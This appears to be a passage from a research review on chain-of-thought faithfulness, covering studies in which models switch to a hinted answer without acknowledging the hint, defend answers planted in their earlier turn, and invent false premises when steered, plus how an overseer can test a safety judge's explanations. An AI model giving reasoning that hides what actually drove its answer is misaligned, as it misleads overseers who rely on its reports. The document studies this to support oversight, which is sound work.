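Reasons written before the answer may not be more revealing than reasons written after it, because the model's answer may already be fixed before it writes its reasoning. Many researchers nevertheless expect them to be more revealing. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), for example, conjectures this before comparing the two orders.

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked eight models for an answer before and after their reasoning, on five sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense, science and analysis. Models distilled from a stronger reasoning model changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect, so the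 researchers also tracked each model's confidence in its final answer after every reasoning step. Confidence stayed mostly flat for the instruction-tuned models but rose for the distilled models, often sharply at the last step.

The researchers then added a misleading cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. They counted the model's reasoning as unfaithful if it switched to that option without acknowledging the cue. In some distilled models, unfaithful reasoning still steadily raised confidence in the suggested answer. On some science questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B acknowledged the cue, but its confidence had been high from the start. Reasoning can therefore be faithful or influence the answer without doing both, which weakens the argument from order in SCOTT. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that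 models with strong initial beliefs mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when initial beliefs were weak.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer inside the network. They used five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four yes-or-no tasks. At the last token before the reasoning, they averaged the internal states that led to "yes" and those that led to "no", and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new state's alignment with this direction then predicted the final answer. The table shows the probability that a random "yes" case scored higher than a random "no" case (the AUC, where 0.5 is chance) and the effect of reasoning on accuracy, both averaged over the five models:

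| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Change in accuracy from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 |
| Judging claims about sports | 0.910 | +9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | +9.7 |

On tasks where reasoning made little difference to accuracy, the answer was almost completely predictable before the reasoning began. Of these tasks, judging social behaviour is the closest to judging safety. A safety judge that reasons first may therefore often be justifying an answer that was already determined, much as an answer-first judge does.

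Being able to predict the answer doesn't show that the model had already decided, because the direction may represent something general, such as how implausible a sentence is, which Cox and colleagues think is likely. So they added the direction to the model's states while it wrote, to push it towards the other answer. This reversed correct answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size did. In one case, the model supported its new answer with the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

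The push also acted on the final answer token, so some reversals may have bypassed the reasoning. The early answers were not fixed either. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of correct answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, but on the anachronisms task, replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the correct answers in every model. The models could do without their reasoning on that task, yet they followed it when it was wrong. Cox and colleagues also tried to steer the answers of one model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, with little success.

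*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* found similar behaviour in three model families. At the end of each option's text, the models recorded how correct that option seemed, and shifting this record led them to invent reasoning for the option it now favoured. The effect was weaker on multi-step mathematics problems, presumably because a model cannot choose an answer before calculating it.

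Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tried to detect such reasoning from a model's internal states. They gave three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. A response counted as motivated if the hint had changed the answer to the hinted option. They set aside responses that mentioned the hint, then trained probes on the rest. Before the model had written anything, the probes separated motivated responses from all others with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82. A narrower task was to tell whether a model that chose the hinted option would have chosen it without the hint. On this task, probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano reading the complete reasoning, and probes applied afterward did better.

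The most effective hint was to put "The answer is (A)" into the model's own earlier turn, then ask it to explain its reasoning and give a final answer. This closely resembles answer-first output, except that the model could still change its answer. It so often kept the original answer that the result suggests a model tends to defend an answer already attributed to it.

### What an overseer can infer

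Explanations carry some information about how a model behaves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a model's answers to related questions, with and without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer. Seeing the explanation raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. The result also held when chain-of-thought text replaced explanations written for users. But an explanation can help with prediction without being faithful. For example, the sentence about chlorine gas would correctly predict the verdicts of a judge that decides by length if the dangerous replies were also the long ones.

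A person overseeing a judge can check whether its reason is true and supports the verdict. But a convincing reason should raise their confidence only slightly if the judge can also write convincing reasons for its mistakes. Suppose the judge is right about 90% of replies, and writes a convincing reason after 95% of its correct verdicts and 80% of its wrong ones. A convincing reason then raises the probability that a verdict is correct from 90% to 91.4%, while an unconvincing one lowers it to 69%. The overseer would do better to use the reasons to find verdicts that need a second look than to approve verdicts.

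To check whether the reason is faithful, the overseer has to test it as a prediction. If the judge called the reply "unsafe" because of chlorine gas, the verdict should change when the reply recommends diluting the bleach with water instead of mixing it with vinegar, and it should stay the same when the reply is cut to half its length. The overseer needs several tests of each kind. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations to identical inputs, so a single change may be due to chance. Another model can write the altered replies, and the judge only has to give a one-word verdict on each.
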